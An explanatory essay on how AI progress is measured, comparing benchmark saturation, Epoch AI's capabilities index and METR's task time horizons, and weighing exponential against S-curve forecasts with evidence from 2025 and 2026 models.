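An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the share an AI system gets right. Scores often start near the bottom by design. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of benchmarks whose makers chose questions that the best AI systems got wrong. Scores can't pass 100%, and they may stop lower because some benchmarks contain errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. The best AI systems then score too high for the benchmark to distinguish them.

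The next table shows expected scores on two benchmarks as ability rises steadily. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, as equally difficult. The scores at ability levels 140 and 150 are Epoch AI's, and the others follow from its formula, explained below.

| Ability on Epoch AI's scale | Expected ARC-AGI score | Expected WeirdML score |
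|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024) | 4% | 23% |
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 (GPT-5, 2025) | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 170 | over 99% | 88% |

Ability rises by 10 points from each row to the next, but the ARC-AGI score rises by 21, 47, 24 and then less than 4 percentage points. GPT-5 came out roughly a year after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that pace, AI systems would reach an ability of 170 in the second half of 2026. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see rapid progress in 2025 and hardly any by late 2026, even though ability had risen steadily. WeirdML would still show clear gains, because its tasks vary more in difficulty.

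The last few percentage points of a benchmark score also represent a lot of improvement. As ability rises from 160 to 170, the share of ARC-AGI puzzles that an AI system gets wrong falls from 4.5% to 0.6%. The ratio of right to wrong answers doubles with every 3.3 points of ability. This ratio corresponds to the one in the first section, between the range already covered on a logistic curve and the range still to come, which also grew exponentially.

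### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the scale used in the table, avoids the ceiling of any single benchmark by combining many. It relies on item-response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. The formula is

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the AI system's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. An AI system whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. It is 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML.

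The benchmarks can be compared because some AI systems took more than one of them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one AI system scores 50% on the first and 5% on the second. The second benchmark must then be 2.9 units harder. A newer AI system that scores 50% on the second is 2.9 units more capable than the first system, even if it never took the first benchmark. Ho and colleagues fitted all capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. The fit did not use release dates, yet the capability of the leading AI systems rose in roughly a straight line over time.

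This line has no natural zero or unit. The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, C − D, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score the same. So does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues originally set the difficulty of one easy benchmark to zero, which put GPT-5 at 2.65 and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 is therefore 46% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the old scale and 15% higher on the new one, but neither percentage is meaningful because the zero is arbitrary.

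The assumption that capability enters through a logistic curve matters more. If we define new scales H = e^C and G = e^D, the formula becomes

expected score = H^α/(H^α + G^α)

This version predicts the same scores. But if C rises by a fixed amount each year, H rises by a fixed percentage. We can't tell from the benchmark results whether capability is "really" C, which grows linearly, or H, which grows exponentially.

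Epoch AI's *FAQ* suggests that a 10-point gain should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but adds that other things people care about may not increase linearly with ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, about five points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so the straight line in ECI and the exponential in time horizons can describe the same progress.

A single number also hides differences in what AI systems do well. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude systems did worse than predicted on a benchmark that includes images. The reverse was true of some of Google's systems. An index with more coding benchmarks would therefore rank Claude higher.

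### From human times to a time horizon

METR's scale measures tasks by how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks for AI systems, mostly in software. For example, identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and METR used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's human time. Researchers estimated the human time for the rest.

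Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each AI system's results:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. If h is one hour and β is 0.9, the AI system has a 78% chance on a 15-minute task and a 22% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is about 13 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

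An AI system can complete tasks longer than its time horizon. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is therefore misleading when it opens by describing the measure as based on the longest task an AI system can complete. The time horizon also doesn't measure how long the AI system itself works.

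METR's formula is the ECI formula with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. The important difference is that METR gets the difficulty from how long tasks take humans, while Epoch AI infers it from the AI systems' own scores.

This similarity has led some critics to suspect that the exponential is built into the measurement. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, recovers the exponential trend using only each AI system's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths. It argues that the logistic formula makes such a trend almost inevitable. A METR employee replied that other formulas also give an exponential, and attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale while overall scores rise at a roughly constant rate.

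The tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. If they were spread evenly across those doublings, and an AI system solved every task up to its time horizon and none beyond, each additional 6% of tasks solved would double the horizon. The score can't rise above 100%, but the time horizon can keep growing if someone adds longer tasks. Still, as another participant in the discussion points out, the trend holds only if new AI systems solve additional tasks on schedule.

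A few tasks can have a large effect. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set contained only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading AI systems improved in 2025. One commenter notes that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in individual horizons, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every AI system's horizon in the same direction.

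Horizons also depend on who is timed doing the tasks. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the developers who maintained the code. If people took ten times as long on every task, all horizons would be ten times longer with the same doubling time, but the doubling time could change if the ratio varied with task length. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming tasks, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for AI systems from 2024. They suspect that the human times for the easier SWE-bench tasks were too low.

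An error that multiplies all human times by a constant shifts the line on a logarithmic chart, and one that raises them all to the same power changes its slope. Neither would turn an exponential into an S-curve. A false plateau or a false acceleration can appear only if the relationship between human time and difficulty itself bends.

### How small gains in reliability become long tasks

Time horizons can grow quickly even when scores on short tasks barely improve. Suppose a task consists of n steps, an AI system completes each one with probability p, and any error ruins the task. It then completes the whole task with probability pⁿ. Setting this to 50% gives

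n = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

| Success per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a benchmark of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can complete.

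The same progress can therefore follow an S-curve on one measure and an exponential on another. If success per step follows a logistic curve towards 100%, the error rate eventually falls by almost the same percentage each year, so task length grows exponentially. In this model, that growth continues only if the error rate keeps falling towards zero. If success per step levels off at 99.9% because some errors are unavoidable, task length levels off at 693 steps.

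The model assumes that errors are independent, that their rate stays constant throughout the task, and that the AI system never corrects a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this model as an illustration, then tests how AI systems behave in practice. Each system had a list of words paired with numbers. In every turn, it received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so it isolated the ability to carry out many simple steps.

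Most of the AI systems were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its totals right within 15 turns. A constant success rate would have to be about 95% per turn to give that result, lower than on the first step, so its accuracy must have fallen. Sinha and colleagues then inserted errors into the record of earlier turns. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the AI systems made. Larger AI systems had the same problem, but Qwen3 systems that reasoned before answering did not.

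Sinha and colleagues also tested how many steps of an addition task AI systems could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If each step had the same independent risk of error, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,900. A difference of only 0.04 percentage points in success per step would then explain why GPT-5 completed five times as many steps. This supports the idea that short tests can miss large gains, but adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where AI systems may also notice and fix their mistakes.

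METR's data don't quite fit a constant risk of failure either. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a constant risk to each minute a human would need for the task, rather than to each step, which gives each AI system a half-life. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on.

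*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the success curve cannot establish that an AI system's risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, each with a constant risk of failure per minute. The long tasks that the system completes will mostly be easy ones, so the risk will seem to fall with length even though it is constant within each task. Running each task several times helps to distinguish a falling risk from varying difficulty, because varying difficulty makes runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. In METR's data, Zhao found no AI system whose repeated runs clearly showed a falling risk, and found some evidence of a rising risk. However, these results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and in METR's newer data they also depend on how METR obtained the times that humans take to complete the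 tasks.

### Is a tenfold gain always the same gain?

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's newer set of 228 tasks and its results for 26 AI systems. They replaced the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

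ln(probability of success/probability of failure) = a − b·f(log₂ t)

Here a is the ability of the AI system, b is a constant shared by all AI systems, and f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty. The data determine the shape of f, and the only constraint is that f never decreases as tasks get longer. If f is a straight line, the result is a version of METR's formula.

Their second model adds item-response theory. Each task's difficulty depends on how long the task takes a human, the family of similar tasks it belongs to, and a random deviation. The model also allows repeated runs of the same task to have similar results. If the runs were independent, Nguyen and Fithian would have expected AI systems to succeed every time or fail every time on about 60% of the tasks they attempted. The actual figure was 83%, so eight runs of one task provide much less information than one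 run of each of eight different tasks.

To test the models, they repeatedly held back about a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results on those families from the rest. Both new models scored better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, although the differences for individual systems were usually inconclusive.

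Task difficulty hardly rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability rises steadily, the true time horizon should grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after that.

To estimate this effect roughly, suppose horizons normally double every seven months, but going from 2 to 30 minutes takes only as much additional ability as one ordinary doubling. The horizon would then grow 15-fold in 7 months instead of 27 months. A forecaster who saw only that stretch would greatly overestimate later growth, and one who compared it with the following years would see a plateau.

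METR's published trend seems to avoid most of this distortion. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of ability and plotted them directly, they got almost exactly METR's chart. Because METR fits a straight line through tasks of all lengths, its estimates track overall ability more closely than the literal 50% point. The chart may therefore be a good guide to the pace of progress even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

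Nguyen and Fithian regard the exponential trend as an empirical finding, because neither they nor METR use release dates to estimate horizons. But they warn that the trend may not hold for longer tasks, because METR's tasks stop at about 30 hours and difficulty could rise faster or slower beyond that.

### What "exponential" can mean

Even if the time horizon could be estimated perfectly, human time might not be the right unit for measuring AI capability. A participant in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot* argues that intellectual ability seldom has a natural unit. An IQ of zero wouldn't mean no intelligence, and twice the chess rating doesn't make someone twice as good at chess. Tests can often show that one AI system is better than another without showing by how much. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 75% on METR's tasks and GPT-5 about 70%, but Claude's time horizon was roughly twice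 as long, so the same improvement could be presented as small or as a doubling.

Whenever the time horizon doubles, it gains as many minutes as all earlier progress added. Treating the horizon as capability itself therefore leads to the strange conclusion that an AI system that doubles the record represents as much progress as everything from the first computer to the previous record holder.

METR employees replied that human time still corresponds to something real. A complex task usually breaks into several simpler ones, they said, so it makes sense that time grows exponentially with complexity. But one of them doubted that an AI system with twice the time horizon should feel twice as good. People would step in half as often, but each intervention would take longer, so the work might go only about 1.2 times as fast.

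Nguyen and Fithian consider the link to human time the main strength of METR's scale, because people understand what an eight-hour task is. An ECI of 150, by contrast, means little by itself. The link to human time makes the time horizon easier to interpret, but it doesn't make it the true scale of capability.

Only a quantity with a true zero can grow exponentially, because percentage increases are meaningless without one. Human working time and the number of steps an AI system can complete both have a true zero, but the ECI does not. "AI capability is growing exponentially" is therefore best understood as a claim about a particular quantity, such as how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI systems complete with a 50% success rate. That claim can be true while the ECI rises in a straight line and scores on each benchmark follow an S-curve.

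The choice of unit can make steady progress look faster or slower, but it can't make a complete halt look like progress. If new AI systems stopped solving tasks that older ones fail, the time horizon and the ECI would both go flat. Forecasters who predict a plateau can make their prediction independent of units by naming tasks they expect AI systems to keep failing.

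## Had AI progress passed its inflection point by 2025?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and dated its inflection point to 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, so their fit implies that the best time horizon would never reach twice its level on that day. Several AI systems have come out since, so this is one of the few claims about an AI plateau that we can already check.

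### METR's exponential

The trend they dispute dates from March 2025, when Kwa, West and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, fitted an exponential to the 50% time horizons of 11 leading AI systems released since 2019. The exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons (R² ≥ 0.96). Kwa and colleagues also tried a linear curve, on which the horizon grows by the same number of minutes every year, and a hyperbola, but both fitted badly.

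They considered curves with more parameters, including a double exponential and an S-curve, but decided against them because, with only 11 data points, such curves would probably fit the noise. They also rejected the S-curve because, without evidence of levelling off, it is "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

An exponential fit with an R² of 0.96 could not exclude a ceiling of two and a half hours, three times the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system at the time. The horizons ranged from a few seconds to about 50 minutes, or roughly ten doublings. If they are spread evenly across those doublings, a line that leaves 4% of the variation unexplained still misses a typical AI system by a factor of about 1.5. An S-curve that has reached a third of its ceiling lies below its starting exponential by the same factor, so the shortfall would be no larger than the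 fit's typical error.

Kwa and colleagues projected that AI systems would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. To test how sensitive such dates are, they randomly altered their data 10,000 times for each source of noise and extrapolated the exponential trend again. This accounts for errors in measuring the trend but not for the chance that growth stops being exponential. They did look for a plateau in the "messier" half of their longer tasks, which resembles real work more closely, and found no sign of one there.

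### An S-curve through the same kind of data

Ge and colleagues used data on 15 AI systems, up to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI coding system from November 2025. Their S-curve had an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. If they measured horizons in minutes, which seems likely given the size of these errors, the S-curve is typically off by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

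They present this result as a correction of METR, which they say found that fitted S-curves have inflection points far in the future. METR's March 2025 paper reports no such fit. Kwa and colleagues argued that the data could not locate an inflection point, and finding one by fitting another curve doesn't refute that argument.

Ge and colleagues later turned their work into *Position*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. They changed the title from a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially to a statement that they are not. In the abstract, they still claim that the inflection point has passed and describe their aim as showing how fragile the exponential forecasts are. They now also call for more rigorous ways of evaluating AI forecasts.

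The S-curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, so it can be estimated from METR's measurements around that date. METR had put the time horizon of GPT-5, from August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes and that of GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. If the curve passes close to GPT-5, its value in June must be lower than in August, and its ceiling can't be much more than twice 2 hours 17 minutes, or about four and a half hours. A rough refit to METR's published horizons, with the inflection point held at 6 June 2025, gives a ceiling of about 210 minutes, or three and a half hours. The refit's average squared error is close to the 27 that Ge and colleagues report.

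The refitted curve also shows why the S-curve fits so much better when errors are measured in minutes. It puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 16 seconds, whereas METR measured around 4 minutes. That estimate is too low by a factor of 15 but adds less than 1 to the average squared error. Missing a recent AI system's horizon by 40 minutes adds 107, even if 40 minutes is only a quarter of that horizon. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so comparing errors in minutes puts it at a large disadvantage.

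They acknowledge that the curves minimise different kinds of error, that theirs has more parameters, and that they tested all the curves on the data used to fit them. They therefore claim only that a plateau is a plausible alternative. A fairer comparison would score the curves on later data, as Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does for four measures of AI capability.

### Three later AI systems

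By May 2026 METR had measured three more Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Their results allow an out-of-sample test, but METR had changed its task suite in the meantime. The new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 137 to 214 minutes. If we raise the S-curve in the same proportion, its ceiling rises to about five and a half hours in the rough refit, and to about seven hours at most.

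The table compares these ceilings with two exponentials. Both start from GPT-5's 214 minutes, so they use no information about its successors that Ge and colleagues lacked. One doubles every seven months, the long-run pace since 2019, and the other every 143 days, METR's earlier estimate for AI systems from 2024. The horizon for Opus 4.5 comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the one for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

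| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 (evaluation) |
| Measured 50% time horizon | 5.3 hours | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours |
| S-curve, rough refit | below 5.5 hours | below 5.5 hours | below 5.5 hours |
| S-curve, highest plausible ceiling | below 7.1 hours | below 7.1 hours | below 7.1 hours |
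| Exponential, doubling every seven months | 5.1 hours | 6.5 hours | 7.3 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 143 days | 6.1 hours | 8.6 hours | 10.4 hours |

Opus 4.5's horizon is compatible with every forecast in the table. METR's estimate on the old suite was already above the ceiling of the refitted curve, but its confidence interval was very wide. Opus 4.6 is much clearer evidence against the S-curve. Its horizon is more than twice the refitted curve's ceiling and 1.7 times the highest plausible ceiling, only eight months after the supposed inflection point.

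Both exponentials were also too low, though the faster one came closest. The horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 in the six months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, which would mean it doubled about every three and a half months. Two noisy measurements can't establish a growth rate, but they are hard to reconcile with growth that had begun to level off in mid-2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the figure for Mythos is only a lower bound. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of the software industry, follows METR's rule of leaving out AI systems above 16 hours when fitting the trend. This avoids relying on poor measurements, but it could also produce a false plateau. If analysts drop every system above 16 hours and keep newer, weaker ones below it, the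 fitted trend will flatten even if the best systems keep improving.

The human completion times are another weakness. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The problem is worst for long tasks. In the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR says that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks have times from people who did them. He had also heard that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

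Errors of this size could greatly change any single horizon, but the S-curve would fit only if they inflated Opus 4.6's horizon by more than a factor of two relative to GPT-5's. One known bias instead understates horizons, because Kwa and colleagues counted only the times of people who succeeded. This makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long tasks that more than half of the people failed, so correcting it would probably lengthen the newest horizons most. METR's March 2026 correction to its statistical model lowered recent horizons by at most 20%.

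The refitted S-curve put GPT-5.1 Codex Max at 77% of its ceiling, but within months an AI system reached more than twice that ceiling. Although the 77% had seemed to meet Debecker and Modis's condition that the data cover at least half of the curve, it was calculated from the ceiling that the fit itself had estimated.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander makes the same criticism with a chart that a commentator called Tenobrus drew after the paper appeared. The next AI system to come out, marked with a star, lies off the fitted curve. One point is weak evidence, and Alexander treats the curve as a forecast, though Ge and colleagues explicitly declined to call it a rigorous one. But saying that an inflection point has already passed commits them to a view about the future, because a slowdown is only an inflection point if growth doesn't speed up again afterwards. METR had also published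 a horizon of more than five hours for Opus 4.5 in January 2026, the month before Ge and colleagues' paper.

Alexander says that anyone who predicts AI will level off below some worrying capability should either model the causes of progress, including data-centre construction and better algorithms, or explain why Lindy's law shouldn't be the default. Fitting a curve to time horizons alone does neither, though Ge and colleagues' second model goes some way towards a causal account.

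### Multiplying S-curves

In the second model, the time horizon is base ability multiplied by reasoning ability. Base ability comes from larger training runs and better data, and reasoning ability comes from the newer kind of post-training that OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. If each follows its own S-curve, progress can seem to stall as base ability flattens and then pick up as reasoning ability grows. Ge and colleagues think this happened in 2024, when many researchers believed AI was reaching a plateau.

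They support the model with a theorem about any number of components, k:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)· … ·σ(x − kα)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, x is time, and α is the time between one inflection point and the next. The theorem divides the history of f into three phases. Before x = 0, all k components grow exponentially, so f grows roughly as e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, f keeps rising, but more and more slowly. After the last one, f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling.

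The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Suppose there are three factors and each doubles every 12 months. The product then doubles every four months. After one factor levels off, it doubles every six months. After a second levels off, it doubles every 12 months, and it stops growing when the third does.

The theorem assumes a fixed set of components that have all been growing from the start. The percentage growth rate can then only fall, because each component's growth rate falls. In METR's data, however, the growth rate rose. Horizons doubled about every seven months over the whole period since 2019, but about every four months in the newer data. A fixed set of S-curves could not produce that increase, but a new component that began to matter in 2024 could. Reasoning is the obvious candidate, and Ge and colleagues describe its arrival as a breakthrough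 that started a second wave.

But if one component can arrive late, so can the next. The theorem then proves little more than that growth stops when people run out of new ideas, which nobody disputes, and it doesn't predict when this will happen. Sustained growth depends on successors arriving on time, as with the chain of S-curves for chips. Ge and colleagues accept that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come, and they leave that question to experts in the field.

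### A second inflection point in June 2026

The dates in the second model come from fitting it to METR's task results. Ge and colleagues fitted three versions, one in which both abilities follow S-curves over time, one with exponentials, and one with flexible splines. The S-curve version had by far the lowest squared error. This comparison is fairer than the one with METR's exponential because the versions share a structure and a fitting method, but it still uses in-sample errors measured in levels.

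According to the fitted product of two S-curves, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, but reasoning ability would keep speeding up until its own inflection point on 6 June 2026. This conflicts with the paper's simple S-curve, which implies that AI progress as a whole was past its inflection point by mid-2025.

The later date also makes the second model harder to test. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. After that, the exponential keeps accelerating in absolute terms, while the second model soon levels off. Opus 4.6 and Mythos came out before that date, so they can't show which forecast is better. If both forecasts were too low for these systems, as the seven-month exponential in the table was, that shows only that progress in early 2026 was faster than either forecast.

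We can still work out what the model rules out. At its inflection point, reasoning ability has one doubling left. Base ability would be 18 months past its own inflection point by then. If it originally doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 86% of its ceiling. The most the time horizon could still grow after 6 June 2026 is therefore

2 × 1/0.86 ≈ 2.3

Slower growth in base ability would leave somewhat more room for further growth, but another fourfold increase in the time horizon would be hard to explain without a third component.

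The June 2026 date is open to doubt even before it is tested. Only the systems released since September 2024 provide much information about reasoning, and the last of them in the fit came out about six months before the estimated inflection point. Ceilings and inflection points estimated from such early data tend to fall close to the present. An independent estimate would have to be based on the limits of post-training, such as Ord's estimate of how much further developers can scale reinforcement learning.

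### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, reaches a more cautious conclusion from the same data. It compares four curves, including one with a ceiling, within a single statistical model. METR first estimates each AI system's horizon and then fits a line through the horizons, whereas the reanalysis estimates the abilities of the AI systems, the difficulty of the tasks and the trend over time together.

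Like Nguyen and Fithian's item-response model, it lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It also lets them differ in how sharply they separate strong systems from weak ones. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from prior assumptions about each unknown and updates them with the data.

The four curves describe how ability changes with release date. A straight line in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% credible interval 3.7 to 5.1). A quadratic curve makes growth superexponential, and a power law allows it to be faster or slower than exponential. The saturating curve is an S-curve in ability, so its ceiling applies to the logarithm of the horizon, whereas the simple fit by Ge and colleagues puts the ceiling on the horizon itself. Under the saturating curve, the horizon could therefore still double many times after the inflection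 point.

The table gives the average forecast for two thresholds at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals. Some forecasters regard the second threshold, 125 years of human work, as the point at which AI could take over programming entirely.

| Curve for ability | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
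| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves differ by ten months on the first date and by two and a half years on the second. On the saturating curve, AI systems never reach those levels of ability. Yet all four curves fit the past about equally well, so the saturating curve's ceiling must come largely from the prior assumptions. The reanalysis also tried a curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, and the data hardly changed the prior assumption about that date.

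According to the reanalysis, the power law provides no evidence of slower-than-exponential growth. This doesn't rule out a later ceiling, because a power law bends gradually over its whole length, while an S-curve can stay almost straight through all the data and bend afterwards.

A METR employee replied that the original version had used only the newer task results, although METR had data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He guessed that the straight line and a power law slightly faster than exponential would best fit the whole period. The author then refitted all four curves to the combined data, and their scores came within about three points of each other instead of six. The extra five years of data therefore did not help to show whether growth has a ceiling. They did show a change of pace shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, visible as a kink that none of the smooth curves fit well.

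The author and METR's staff disagreed more about how capable AI systems already are. At 80% success, the reanalysis estimated horizons about a tenth as long as METR's. An 80% horizon is the task length at which a system has an 80% chance of success, either on a task of average difficulty for that length or on one drawn at random. The second definition gives a shorter horizon, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than easy ones raise it. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, the METR employee read off about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

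The METR employee and the statistician thought METR's method was already closer to the second definition, because it includes hard and easy tasks of the same length when it fits each success curve. In a separate Bayesian analysis, the statistician had found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading systems. He suspected the reanalysis had treated errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. The author agreed that this could explain the gap if measured times existed for only some of the tasks.

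According to the reanalysis, the dispute has little effect on forecasts, shifting dates by no more than about a year. But its own figures show a 20-month shift on the linear curve, where AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 80% success in February 2029 under the first definition and in October 2030 under the second. The shift is 11 months on the quadratic curve, because a lower starting level causes less delay when growth accelerates.

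An AI system with a one-month time horizon would be strong evidence against the fitted saturating curve. But the longest tasks in METR's current suite take people about 30 hours, so the suite could not reliably measure such a system.

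## Has AI progress sped up, held steady or slowed in 2026?

None of the main benchmark measures shows AI progress slowing in 2026. The best scores across the industry seem to have kept rising at roughly the faster pace that began in 2024. Anthropic's systems may have improved about twice as fast as before. The best evidence for slower progress comes from company records of how often AI systems finish real research tasks without help.

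### Eight curves, none with a ceiling

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures, including the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. It built the other two from mathematics benchmarks and from WeirdML V2, using the same kind of formula as for the ECI. A straight line on any of these measures means steady progress, which for time horizons is exponential growth.

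Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line that may break once, a hyperbola, four other curves that steepen gradually, and a pair of separate lines, one for AI systems trained to reason and one for all others.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the earliest results and predicted the later ones, then repeated this after adding one more result at a time. It scored the curves mainly by their typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI ran the test with the data prepared in four ways, partly because a burst of releases can look like faster progress, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

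The pair of lines predicted best across three of the four measures combined. Reasoning systems started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, because a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives AI systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning systems, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

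This out-of-sample test could not have favoured an S-curve, because none of the eight candidates has a ceiling. Epoch AI required the gradually changing curves to steepen or stay straight, so a slowdown could only have appeared as a lower slope on one of the straight segments. The pair of lines also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 would not have known to treat reasoning systems separately.

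For time horizons, the two lines represent a switch from one exponential to a faster one, not superexponential growth. The switch is much like the change in the cost of computing in the 1940s.

### The pace across the industry

Epoch AI estimates that the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI uses an internal version of the index and gets 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). If five points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, it doubles every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's rate and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. The difference is too small to establish an acceleration, because the two estimates cover different periods and use different versions of the index.

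The growth rate of METR's time horizons depends on where the fit starts. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, estimates that they grew about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months or so) and about tenfold a year more recently (doubling about every 3.6 months). A single trend line from 2019 onwards averages the two rates. The post predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

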